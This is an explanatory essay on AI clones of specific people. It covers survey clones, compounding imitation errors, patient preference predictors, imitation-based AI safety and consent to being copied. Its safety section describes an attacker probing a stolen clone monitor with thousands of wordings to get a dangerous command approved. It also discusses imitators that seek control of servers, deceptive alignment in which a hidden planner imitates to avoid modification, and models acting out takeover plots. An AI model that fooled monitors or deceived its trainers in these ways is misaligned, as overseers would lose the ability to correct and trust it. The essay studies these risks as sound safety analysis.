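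A person's values can also stay the same while events change how that person acts on them. Someone who puts safety first might avoid restaurants in April 2020 and return once the danger has passed. Zhang and Ma tested whether clones take account of such events, using a study that surveyed Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. They built clones of the participants and asked the clones questions from the August 8, 2020 survey. Some prompts gave the date or a summary of the pandemic at that point, and some gave neither. Others replaced COVID-19 with an invented "BEIGUO pandemic" and sometimes moved the date into the past or future.

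These changes made almost no difference to accuracy for three of the four models. It stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% for DeepSeek V4-Flash, between 78.4% and 78.8% for Gemma-4-31B-it and between 76.7% and 77.1% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Only gpt-oss-120b did worse with invented events and past dates, at 73.6% to 74.9%. The models usually identified the date and event correctly when asked, so they had not simply missed the information. Adding real dates and context across all 16 surveys did not consistently improve accuracy.

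Zhang and Ma conclude that the models detected the historical circumstances but gave them little weight. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the clones already had the person's other answers from the same survey, including answers about the pandemic. If someone has just reported being afraid of crowded shops, the date adds little information. Accuracy can also stay constant while individual answers change. A stricter test with the same data would build clones from people's April answers, give the clones a description of what happened by August, and check whether the clones of people who changed their minds changed their answers too.

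### How small errors can accumulate

A clone's own mistakes can also put it in unfamiliar situations, like the self-driving car that drifts off the road. If it negotiates by email for Nora and makes a promise in its fifth message that she would never have made, it has to deal with that promise in every later message.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can be. Let ε be the probability that the imitator makes a mistake at one step, measured in the situations that the person gets into. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number over *T* steps would be ε*T*. But a mistake at an early step can spoil all the steps after it. In the worst case, each chance of a mistake is multiplied by the number of steps remaining:

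$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

The total therefore grows with the square of *T*. The usual statement of the result is a simpler and looser upper bound, ε*T*². With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, it allows 100 mistakes, which is every step and so excludes nothing. The actual number depends on what happens after a mistake:

| After a mistake, the clone | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
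|---|---|
| Continues as if nothing had happened | 1 |
| Gets back on course after three wrong steps | About 3 |
| Stays wrong until another mistake happens to reverse the first | About 29 |
| Never gets back on course | About 37 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula quoted by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The formula describes a simple problem in which each output depends on the one before. The other figures come from direct arithmetic. Even the clone that never recovers stays well below the bound, because its first mistake usually comes partway through the sequence.

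This problem doesn't arise with separate survey questions if the clone's earlier answers are not in the prompt, so most tests of survey clones can't detect it. In longer tasks, much depends on whether the clone can recover from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the task's length, *T*, if the clone can recover from any single mistake within a few steps. However, ε must then be the error rate in the situations that the clone's own actions lead to, where the person's record may be of no use.

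They therefore propose a method called DAgger, in which the imitator acts, the expert says what to do in each situation it reaches, and the answers are added to the training data. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. For the email clone, Nora would read its drafts, including those that followed the unwise promise, and write what she would have sent instead.

The training method also matters. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that ordinary behavioral cloning with the likelihood objective can avoid quadratic growth without further questions to the expert. The result requires that the same policy apply at every step, that the set of policies searched include the expert's, and that the expert always act the same way in the same situation. For experts whose choices vary, as Nora's do, the paper finds that quadratic growth can be unavoidable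 unless recovery from mistakes is possible.

How severely a clone's errors compound also depends on whether its actions come from a fixed list or a continuous range. A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as milder in such settings. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In theory, a clone that copies someone's movements is therefore more vulnerable to compounding errors than one that copies their emails.

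### Speaking for a patient who cannot decide

DAgger needs a person who can answer questions, and in the hardest proposed use of a clone, that person no longer can. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

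Many countries expect relatives who decide for a patient unable to decide for herself to use *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into two parts. The first is the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she were able to. The second is the moral claim that the right decision is the one she would make.

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally set out an earlier, statistical proposal in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about hypothetical treatments, then predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age, gender and religion. Critics objected that the preferences of similar people are the wrong kind of reason for a decision about S.

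Earp and colleagues propose a personalized predictor, or P4, to meet this objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on S's emails, posts, health records and past treatment decisions, and ideally on her answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. It would predict which treatment she would choose, how much of the decision she would want to leave to her family, and how certain she would be about both. From her writing, it might predict that she would want the feeding tube even if most women her age would refuse it.

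The main argument for a P4 is that relatives, who now make these decisions, often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility distressing. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time, while guessing on a yes/no question would be right 50% of the time. Earp and colleagues' description of relatives' accuracy as close to chance, at least where medicine favors neither option, is therefore too harsh as a general claim. Where accuracy is that low, even a modest improvement would be useful. A P4 that only matched relatives could still help patients who have none.

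### Objections to the predictor

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, object that the model might attribute the most common view in its training data to a patient who held the opposite one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer that better fine-tuning may solve this technical problem. They may be right, but the mega-study found this fault in clones given hundreds of answers from each person. The fault is also most dangerous for patients with unusual views, who have the most to gain from a personal prediction.

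Starke and Jox also hold that respecting a patient means understanding the patient's reasons, which requires knowing the patient for a long time. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know that Grandpa would not want treatment if he were in a coma with little chance of recovery, even without knowing why. They also imagine a P4 citing evidence, such as an email in which a patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

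The email is a good answer to the objection, because relatives can read it and judge how seriously John meant it. A reason the model writes is a much weaker answer, since it may not be what produced the prediction.

But the example also raises the dilemma in the title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If John left a clear statement, a search program could find it, and a prediction would be unnecessary. If he left nothing relevant, a model trained on his emails has little evidence beyond what people like him tend to want. The dilemma leaves out the cases in between, where hundreds of small remarks suggest the same preference and no relative could read them all. A P4 could be most useful in those cases, although survey clones have so far been poor at answering questions only loosely related to their records.

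A patient may not want the more accurate judge to decide for her. S might prefer her husband to decide, even if he is wrong more often, because he has to live with the decision. A P4 is supposed to predict such preferences too, but it would need separate evidence about them.

### Tests so far

Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype when they replied to their critics in 2026. They cite the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study as evidence that a model can predict preferences with about 85% accuracy, but that figure is a normalized accuracy from a general social survey, not from medical decisions.

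*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and others, is the closest medical test. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used data likely to be in health records, and a third used more information about personal preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

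This result supports statistical prediction more than it supports cloning. None of the three predictors was a language model trained on someone's writing, and the one with only demographic data also outperformed partners. The 70.6% is hard to judge without the score for giving everyone the most common answer.

Language models have had similar scores. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of choices between treatments from a sample of earlier choices. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then leveled off. But in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues caution that such results of about 70% came from data in which patients' preferences were similar. They consider it an open question whether the models can predict how individuals differ.

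*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore's medical school, reports a higher figure of 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no details of the test. The prototype learns from a person's choices in medical scenarios and explains its recommendations. If participants saw a recommendation before giving their own view, some of the agreement could come from persuasion rather than accurate prediction.

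### When there may be no right answer

All of these tests compare a prediction with what someone said while able to decide. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can obtain such an answer for S. Patients who recover can report what they want now, but the illness may have changed their views. Earp and colleagues think the best available test is to ask healthy people about imagined illnesses and, where possible, to question people shortly before they lose capacity and after they regain it. These tests are worth running, but an answer about an imagined illness is only a stated intention, like Nora's promise to return a wallet.

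S may never have formed a view about life in a vegetative state. Her answer might have depended on whether a doctor first mentioned the small chance of improvement or the years of dependence. If so, she had no single preference for a P4 to predict. A perfect model of S might give a 55% probability that she would choose to continue the feeding tube, and reporting only the more likely choice would make it seem that she had given an instruction when she was undecided. The P4 should report the 55%, and her family and doctors should decide on other grounds, such as her best interests.

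Asking people about their preferences can change those preferences or create new ones. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make medical decisions for them by working through five scenarios. Nine changed at least one stated preference during the process, and some did so to steer the agent's reasoning rather than because their own views had shifted. A record of someone's preferences can therefore partly reflect their attempts to manage the system.

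Other patients had a clear view but would have changed it. Someone who dreaded losing the ability to speak may find, a year after a stroke, that life without speech is well worth living. A model could predict what this person would have said the day before the stroke, or what they would say after living with its effects. Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences people held when they were last able to decide, which are also the preferences found in the records. But choosing which version of the person should have authority is a moral decision, and it can't be justified by measuring the model's accuracy.

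For these reasons, a P4 would be most useful before anyone needs it. Earp and colleagues credit two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, with the idea of using it to draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. The prediction would then become the person's own decision, and the builder would learn where the clone was wrong. At 25, S could have read such a draft and either rewritten the passage about feeding tubes or crossed it out and left the decision to her husband.

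## Copies of trusted people as a way to make AI safe

Some AI safety researchers want trusted people to have final authority over powerful AI, much as a patient who corrects her P4's draft has final authority over her own treatment. Clones of the trusted people would do most of the work. For example, a careful engineer can't read every command that thousands of AI agents try to run on a company's servers, but clones of the engineer could read them all and block the ones the engineer would block.

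The hope is that a clone inherits its source person's safety along with the person's judgment. The argument has four premises:

1. The trusted person would almost certainly not cause a disaster in this job.
2. The clone does only what that person would do in the same situation.
3. The rest of the world responds to the clone as it would to the person.
4. The clone is capable enough to be useful, for example by checking the work of other AI systems.

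If the first three are true, the clone would almost certainly not cause a disaster either. The fourth makes it worth building.

The third premise is easy to overlook. An attacker who wants a dangerous command approved could try 10,000 wordings on a stolen copy of the clone and then submit the one that worked. The real engineer would become suspicious after the first few attempts.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

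Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with a mathematical guarantee for the second premise. It shares a job with the person, whom they call the demonstrator, and can hand over any decision. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It weighs many models of how the person acts. Whenever the person makes a choice, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
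2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the imitator works with Nora, the bookkeeper, and a customer wants a refund without a receipt. There are three models of Nora, and α is 0.05.

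| | Weight | Refund | Refuse | Refer to a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 0.37 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Model C (dropped) | 0.03 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Imitator acting alone | – | 50% | 20% | 5% |

The imitator's own probabilities add up to 75%, so it asks Nora 25% of the time. It would always ask her about the customer who accidentally paid twice in cash, whereas an ordinary clone would have guessed. The rule "never deceive" gives keeping the money a probability of zero, and the rule about discovery gives returning it a probability of zero, so the imitator can't do either without asking her.

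If the true model of Nora is among those kept, the imitator acting alone is never more likely to take an action than she would be. Asking her adds at most the same probability again, so at any one step no action is more than twice as likely as it would be if Nora were acting herself. These increases could multiply over many steps, so the guarantee depends on the imitator asking less and less often.

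Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes/no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't fit. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over roughly 12,000 recommendations, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

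For the general result, let θₜ be the probability of asking at step *t*, |A| the number of possible actions and *w* the weight that the true model has at the start. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \leq s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Since the sum is finite even over an endless run, the imitator needs to ask less and less often. The probability that the true model is always among those kept is at least 1 − α/*w*. If it is, a theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that the imitator causes any given bad event. This limit approaches zero as the event becomes less likely with the person in charge.

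The limit approaches zero extremely slowly. For a run of *t* steps, it falls below 100% only if the event's probability with the person in charge is below about *e* to the power of −(*t*²*s*)^(1/3). In an easy case with two possible actions, half of the starting weight on the true model, α = 0.1 and a million steps, the theorem excludes nothing unless the person would cause the event less than once in 10^214,000 such runs. So the result matters as a proof that safe imitation is possible in principle, but it provides no usable safety margin. The travel agency case is more encouraging, because the imitator did far better there than the theorem guarantees.

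Unlike earlier guarantees for imitation, the theorem does not require a world that restarts after a mistake, such as one where a self-driving car is replaced each time it crashes. But it does assume that one of the models matches the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible. It also requires someone to set α well below *w* without knowing *w*, as well as the third premise above, which they call fairness.

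### Whether the person stays trustworthy

The theorem compares the imitator with the person, so it offers no protection against anything the person would do. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even ordinary people are safe enough to copy, at least as far as human extinction is concerned. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that gained such control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from one.

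On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Matthew replied to Cohen and Hutter that nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so we can't learn from history who would want to. A defender of the paper answered that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they could threaten anyone, and that people gain power gradually. Matthew doubted this, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted to take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. Matthew agrees that imitators are probably safe, but for the much less reassuring reason that they will be weak.

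Matthew is right that the historical record mostly shows what people were able to do. Copying a carefully chosen person instead of a random one helps, but we trust that person because of how they have behaved with ordinary amounts of power. The argument also covers only extinction, but a ruler who wants living subjects could still do enormous harm.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, calls such weaknesses *human safety problems*. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People developed their moral judgment in a narrow range of situations. An AI could give them power faster than their judgment can adapt, or find wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. Dai's later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes risks from interactions between humans and AI.

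One of Dai's examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Someone has to decide whether to shut the game down, and whether saving a copy first makes that acceptable. A person's instincts provide little guidance here, and a faithful clone would have the same instincts. Some of Dai's readers put more trust in instinct, since it can stop someone whose grand theory of society calls for mass killing. Each view seems right about some cases, which makes it hard to know when to trust the clone.

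Even a familiar flaw becomes more dangerous when many fast copies share it. Suppose one in 10 million of the engineer's decisions is disastrous. Over a career of a million decisions, the engineer has about a 10% chance of making even one disastrous decision. Clones that together make 100 million decisions a day would make about ten a day. So even if each clone is a perfect copy, the first premise can be true of the engineer's job without being true of the clones' job.

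The usual proposals are to keep the clones' work close to what the person has done before and to limit what they can do without approval. Dai has also suggested deferring to idealized people, such as emulations living in a safe and familiar virtual environment. This setup would protect them from manipulation, but nobody can build it yet.

### Whether the clone is an imitator inside

A clone can match every recorded action without making decisions the way the person does. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that this might be dangerous. People plan, so a flexible model trained on their decisions will probably learn to plan too, but it won't learn exactly the same process. For example, an engineer might plan only a month ahead and stop working on the servers once they are reliable enough. A model that learned to plan without these limits might keep seeking more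 control over the servers. Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is, since small mistakes in the imitation may be harmless.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a model intelligent enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from limitless planning. Nobody in the training data seized the world's resources to make sure of finishing a project, so a model that predicts such behavior fits the data badly, and training will correct it. Krueger has suggested in discussion that a neural network might learn planning in general first and the human limits only later, which would leave a dangerous period. This risk seems manageable if the builder doesn't let the model act until training is over, but it is a good argument against using half-trained clones.

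*Deceptive alignment* is more troubling, because training might not correct it. A model could contain a hidden planner with its own goals that imitates the person well during training only to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter respond that training an imitator rewards accurate predictions, which gives a hidden planner no reason to have goals beyond the next parameter update. They also argue that the planner would contribute nothing, because another part of the network would have to do the imitating and the planner would only approve the result, so training should put the planner's parameters to better use.

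They acknowledge that this is not conclusive. It also applies only to pure imitation, while most current clones start from a base model whose post-training could have given it goals of its own.

The same limitation applies to Cohen and Hutter's reply to people who fear that a model imitating a story about a superintelligence would act out the plot and take over the world. They argue that no human author knows a plan that would work, so a faithful imitation of the author can't contain one. But a hyper-rational clone may know things the author never did, so the author's ignorance is a weak safeguard.

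### Whether a clone is capable enough

The fourth premise fails if the work requires more than the person can do. Leike and colleagues note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. The imitator can be faster and more consistent, as the clean-up effect shows, but they expect other kinds of AI to overtake it. They suggest that imitators could still serve as research assistants that help make more capable systems safe.

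Checking work is often easier than doing it, so a clone might oversee a system somewhat more capable than itself. But a clone of a chess grandmaster, for example, couldn't tell whether a stronger program's strange move was brilliant or a deliberate mistake, because the grandmaster couldn't either.

People also learn on the job. After a year of research, a scientist understands things that no record of their earlier behavior contains, and a clone of the earlier scientist may never reach that understanding. A builder could let the clone keep learning by rewarding it for results, but then the safety argument no longer applies. For example, a Pac-Man program that learns from players who never eat the ghosts will soon start eating them if it then trains for a higher score.

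Researchers have proposed two ways to get more out of imitation while keeping it safe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) proposes having a model predict people under conditions that have never occurred, such as a future in which researchers know more than anyone does today. The output could then be better than anything in the training data, but no better than what some conceivable human could produce. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that assumes the worst when it is unsure and defers to a human mentor. This agent might also surpass its mentor, though the paper proves this only in a toy case and otherwise argues for it informally.

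### A person who consults copies of themselves

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed making a clone more capable by letting it consult other clones of the same person. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer. The imitated person has the same machine, so each copy can consult further copies. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for the paper's title.

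Suppose the engineer has one hour to decide whether a new program is safe for a power grid. The engineer splits the question into ten parts and gives each to a copy, which also has an hour and can split its part into ten. With three levels of copies below the engineer, 1,111 hours of work go into a single answer. A builder could approximate this by training a clone of the engineer working alone, then a clone of the engineer with access to the first clone, and so on. Allowing unlimited levels of copies would require infinitely many rounds of training.

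*Humans Consulting HCH* calls the arrangement the best precise model so far of a person's "enlightened judgment," but also problematic. It is unclear whether a thousand separate hours can replace a year of thought by one person who keeps the whole problem in mind. Some problems may not divide into parts that a newcomer can solve in an hour.

The copies also share one person's blind spots. Suppose the engineer answers 10% of yes/no questions wrong, and nine copies vote on each one. If the errors are independent slips, the majority will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If they are systematic, all nine copies will be wrong on the same questions, so the vote will still be wrong 10% of the time, and the copies' agreement will make those wrong answers look strongly confirmed.

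Copying several people would help, just as averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists improved their accuracy. But everyone in the group has to be trustworthy, and they may still share the misconceptions of their profession.

### Written principles and current practice

The main alternative is to write down how the AI should behave. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then trains on the revisions. A model also uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and these judgments provide the reward for further training.

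Anyone can read, debate and change written principles, and they don't have to include one individual's flaws. But they leave gaps, as when a rule against deleting customer data doesn't settle what to do about an old test database that contains a few real names. The engineer would know, and a good clone might. A clone also has a clearer test, because its builder can ask the engineer, whereas people may disagree about what a principle requires. With either approach, a model can still behave well in every observed case for the wrong reasons.

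Some researchers doubt that a safe AI needs a human character. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) presents alignment as "robust reasonable compliance," which an AI could achieve without resembling any particular person. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes seriously the concern that training will produce strange drives that become catastrophic in new situations, but finds it less worrying for AI of intermediate capability. If that is right, companies could use such systems for safety research without first solving the harder problem of copying a person faithfully.

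It is unclear whether any laboratory has tried to make an AI safe by copying one trusted person. Companies do restrain language models by having them imitate people in general. When they train a model with rewards, they often penalize it for straying too far from an earlier version that only predicts text. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can fail to restrain an advanced system, even if the earlier version is a good statistical model of a trusted person.

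The weakness comes from the model's uncertainty. Suppose that in some unfamiliar situation the engineer would shut down the whole network one time in a million, but the model has no data on the engineer in that situation and estimates the probability at 1%. The penalty for always taking an action is the natural logarithm of one over the model's estimate of its probability. The penalty for the shutdown is therefore 4.6, when an accurate estimate would make it 13.8, so a much smaller reward can outweigh it.

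Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the restraint instead. If the models this imitator keeps include the true model of the engineer, it gives the shutdown a probability of at most one in a million when it acts alone. But the exact calculation is still computationally intractable, so a company would have to use an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

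## Consent to being copied

An engineer whose clones guard a company's servers has to agree to more than handing over some old work records. The company may want to use the clones on systems the engineer has never seen, or keep them running after the engineer leaves for a competitor. A source person can consent to four separate things:

1. giving data, such as an interview, a set of emails or a record of chess games
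2. having someone make a model that imitates them
3. each use of that model, such as answering surveys or screening job applicants
4. each answer the model gives in their name

A person can agree to share their data without agreeing to be copied, and can agree to one use of a copy without agreeing to other uses or to every answer it gives. A chess player may publish thousands of games and still object when an opponent trains against a copy of the player. A doctor may let a hospital use a clone to teach students but not to treat patients. A patient who corrects and signs the directive that her preference predictor drafted has consented to each answer in it, but few other uses allow that, because people are unlikely to approve 150 survey answers every time a researcher runs a study.

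### A question the person declined

Suppose Elena takes part in a study like Park and colleagues'. She completes the interview and the survey but skips one question, about whether discrimination is the main reason Black Americans have lower incomes on average. A year later, another researcher asks her clone that question, and it answers "no."

Elena gave her data but skipped one question. Even if she also agreed to the clone and to its use in research on public opinion, she never agreed to give that answer, and skipping the question was her only way to refuse.

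How much this wrongs Elena depends partly on why she skipped the question. If she has a view and wanted to keep it private, a correct answer reveals it. If she has no view, any answer attributes one to her, and if she thought the question too crude, both options misrepresent her. A wrong answer is also hard to correct, because she would have to state the view she had chosen not to give.

The clone's answer isn't faithful to Elena's behavior either, since she declined to answer when asked. A clone that must pick one of the listed options can't decline unless refusal is on the list. Builders could add that option and block every question the person skipped. But a block on the exact wording would be easy to get around, for example by asking the clone whether hard work is enough for Black Americans to succeed. The block would have to cover the whole subject, so the survey should let Elena mark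 whether she is skipping a question or a topic.

### Whether consent to data covers inferences

The researcher might defend the clone's answer as follows:

1. Elena freely gave the study her interview and survey answers.
2. People who properly hold information may draw conclusions from it without asking again.
3. The clone's answer is a conclusion from what Elena gave.

It follows that nobody needed further consent.

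Much ordinary practice supports the second premise. An old friend may guess what Elena thinks about discrimination, and she can't forbid it. For decades, statisticians have filled in skipped survey answers by predicting them from the respondent's other answers, a method called *imputation*. They don't ask each respondent's permission, and a good deal of social science would be impossible if they had to.

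The first premise is true, but Elena may not have known how much her answers would reveal. A newer base model made Park and colleagues' clones more accurate without more data from the participants. A consent form can also mislead people by using the term "digital twin," which Annoni and colleagues criticize, instead of a plainer description.

The third premise is only partly true. Park and colleagues' interviews gave no basis for about half of the survey answers. For those questions, the clone's answer is mostly a guess about people like Elena, presented as hers, and she didn't consent to that by describing her childhood.

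But the main problem is that the second premise covers only drawing a conclusion, not everything someone might do with it. Elena's friend may guess her opinion but shouldn't publish the guess as hers or sell it to her employer. Imputation is harmless largely because statisticians use the filled-in values to calculate averages, and nobody looks at the one filled in for Elena.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues discuss a similar case in chess. Players routinely study an opponent's published games, which takes effort and skill. A clone of the opponent makes this preparation much easier. Players can face it as often as they like, take back moves, or have a stronger program search it for weaknesses. McIlroy-Young and colleagues think the question of consent remains even if all the data were public and the opponent knew about them.

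Their example of a job interview is more troubling. A candidate who practices on a clone of the interviewer might learn that the interviewer owns two dogs and went through a difficult divorce, and then bring up these subjects to seem sympathetic. In a real conversation, people usually have to reveal something about themselves to find out such things. With the clone, the candidate would find them out while the interviewer learned nothing about the candidate and didn't even know the practice had taken place.

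The researcher's argument works for a study that asks 1,000 clones about discrimination and reports only the average, which is close to imputation, but not once someone treats the answer from Elena's clone as her own.

### Other people with a stake

McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish four roles: the target (the source person), the creator who builds the model, the operator who uses it, and the interactor who deals with it. In one of their examples, an online tutoring company clones a popular and idiosyncratic tutor to fill in when the tutor is sick. If parents are just as satisfied with the clone, the company may stop employing the tutor, and perhaps the other tutors too.

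Automation usually replaces people who do generic work, but this tutor was valuable for being hard to replace. The tutor therefore has an interest in payment as well as privacy, and permission to record some lessons doesn't settle what the company owes the tutor for a clone. Students and parents have an interest in knowing whether they are dealing with the tutor or the copy.

The four roles leave out people who merely appear in the data. Park and colleagues used an interview script that asks about experiences of arrest, including those of family members and friends. A participant might describe the arrest of a brother who hasn't consented to any use of his information. Anyone with access to the clone could then ask about him, and its answers might include made-up details of the offense. Removing his name wouldn't help much, because people who know the participant could still identify him.

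Deleting the passage would be safer and would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since the clones did almost as well with most of each transcript missing. Passages about family may matter more than random ones for some questions, such as those about the police, but this is easy to test.

A faithful clone can also expose the faults of the person it copies. An expert who agrees to be copied for their knowledge may not have considered that the clone could copy their temper too. Builders should let the expert question the clone before anyone else does, and let the expert withdraw it if they don't like what they find. The expert might instead ask for a calmer version, which raises the same conflict as filtering out prejudice, and builders would have to tell users about the edit.

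A bad clone may show faults that the person doesn't have. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that the damage to the person's reputation could grow as clones improve, because people are more likely to believe an accurate clone. For example, if a crude clone gives 20 damaging false answers out of 100 and listeners believe a tenth of them, they end up with two false beliefs. If a better clone gives only five such answers but listeners believe four fifths of them, they end up with four false beliefs.

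Even openly fictional words can be wrongly attributed to a real person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues mention Mark Felt, the secret source in the Watergate scandal. His obituaries credited him with the line "Follow the money," which a screenwriter had written for the character based on him.

### Conditions for a permissible clone

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a general test in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024). They hold that making and using a clone is permissible if it meets five conditions:

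1. The source person has given informed consent to its creation and continued use.
2. It has at least some positive value.
3. People who deal with it know what it is.
4. Those responsible take appropriate steps to reduce harm and risk.
5. The situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

The first condition rightly requires more than consent to data, but one signature could satisfy it for years of uses that nobody has described yet, and it doesn't mention individual answers. Elena's clone might pass, and so might the clone that talks about a participant's brother, unless the fourth condition rules it out. The phrase "appropriate steps" is too vague for a builder to know what to do about the brother. The second condition excludes very little, since almost any product has some value to someone.

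The person being copied can't settle alone whether a conversation needs a real person. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School, teaches more than 500 students a year and offered them meetings with an AI double. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), the students wanted to meet Shipley instead. They might well have accepted the double for a midnight question about the reading list. The people on the other side of the conversation are often the best judges of this, and a builder can ask them.

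Danaher and Nyholm's principle is a sufficient condition for permissibility, so a clone that doesn't meet it isn't necessarily wrong. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether it is permissible to clone people who died before anyone could have asked for their consent.

### Current practice

Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* describes the safeguards for Park and colleagues' clones, which may be the strictest in use. Researchers must apply for access and give strict assurances about privacy. A log of every use lets participants see what their clone is doing, and they can withdraw it everywhere it is running. Joon Sung Park, who led the project, compares a clone to genomic data and thinks it should belong to the person it portrays.

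This gives participants real control over how their clones are used, but they can act on a particular answer only after the clone has given it. Elena could find the answer about discrimination in the log and withdraw her clone, but the other researcher would already have read it. She would also have to keep checking the log, which few people are likely to do for long. The comparison with genomes also extends to relatives, though Park may not have intended this. A genome contains information about relatives who never gave a sample, much as an interview contains information about a brother.

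In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), Park and colleagues call on policymakers and researchers to ensure that clones of specific people are monitored and that those people have ways to consent. They list harm to privacy and reputation among the risks.

With an open dataset such as Twin-2K-500, anyone can download the survey records and build the clones. No one logs what people do with them, and a participant who changed their mind couldn't recall the copies already downloaded. But the data had to be public for Ahn and colleagues to show how little those clones captured about individuals.

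Leaving out names protects participants only partly, because a detailed record of behavior can identify a person, as it did for the chess players. In a survey, 29 independent yes/no questions that each split people evenly would have about 537 million possible sets of answers, more than the number of Americans. Real questions overlap, so singling someone out would take more of them, but Twin-2K-500 has over 500. Identifying a participant would still require matching information from another source, such as posts under the person's real name.

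Executives who clone themselves seem to avoid the problem of consent, because the person being copied also creates and operates the clone. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built a clone of himself from podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He first used it to draft texts, then opened it to the company's more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before they bring something to him.

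But internal communications usually involve other people. If they include an employee's complaint to Allaire, the clone could reveal it to a colleague. Employees also need to know whether Allaire can read their conversations with the clone, since they might otherwise tell it things they would never tell him. And they can rehearse a proposal until the clone responds favorably. McIlroy-Young and colleagues worry about this kind of preparation for job interviews, but Allaire has invited it.

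Agreeing to one use of a copy doesn't mean agreeing to every use, even at a friendly company. An employee of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, made a video avatar of its head of sales for an internal meeting and showed him riding a horse in a cowboy costume. The video was a joke and copied only his appearance, but a person could easily agree to the avatar and still object to being shown that way.

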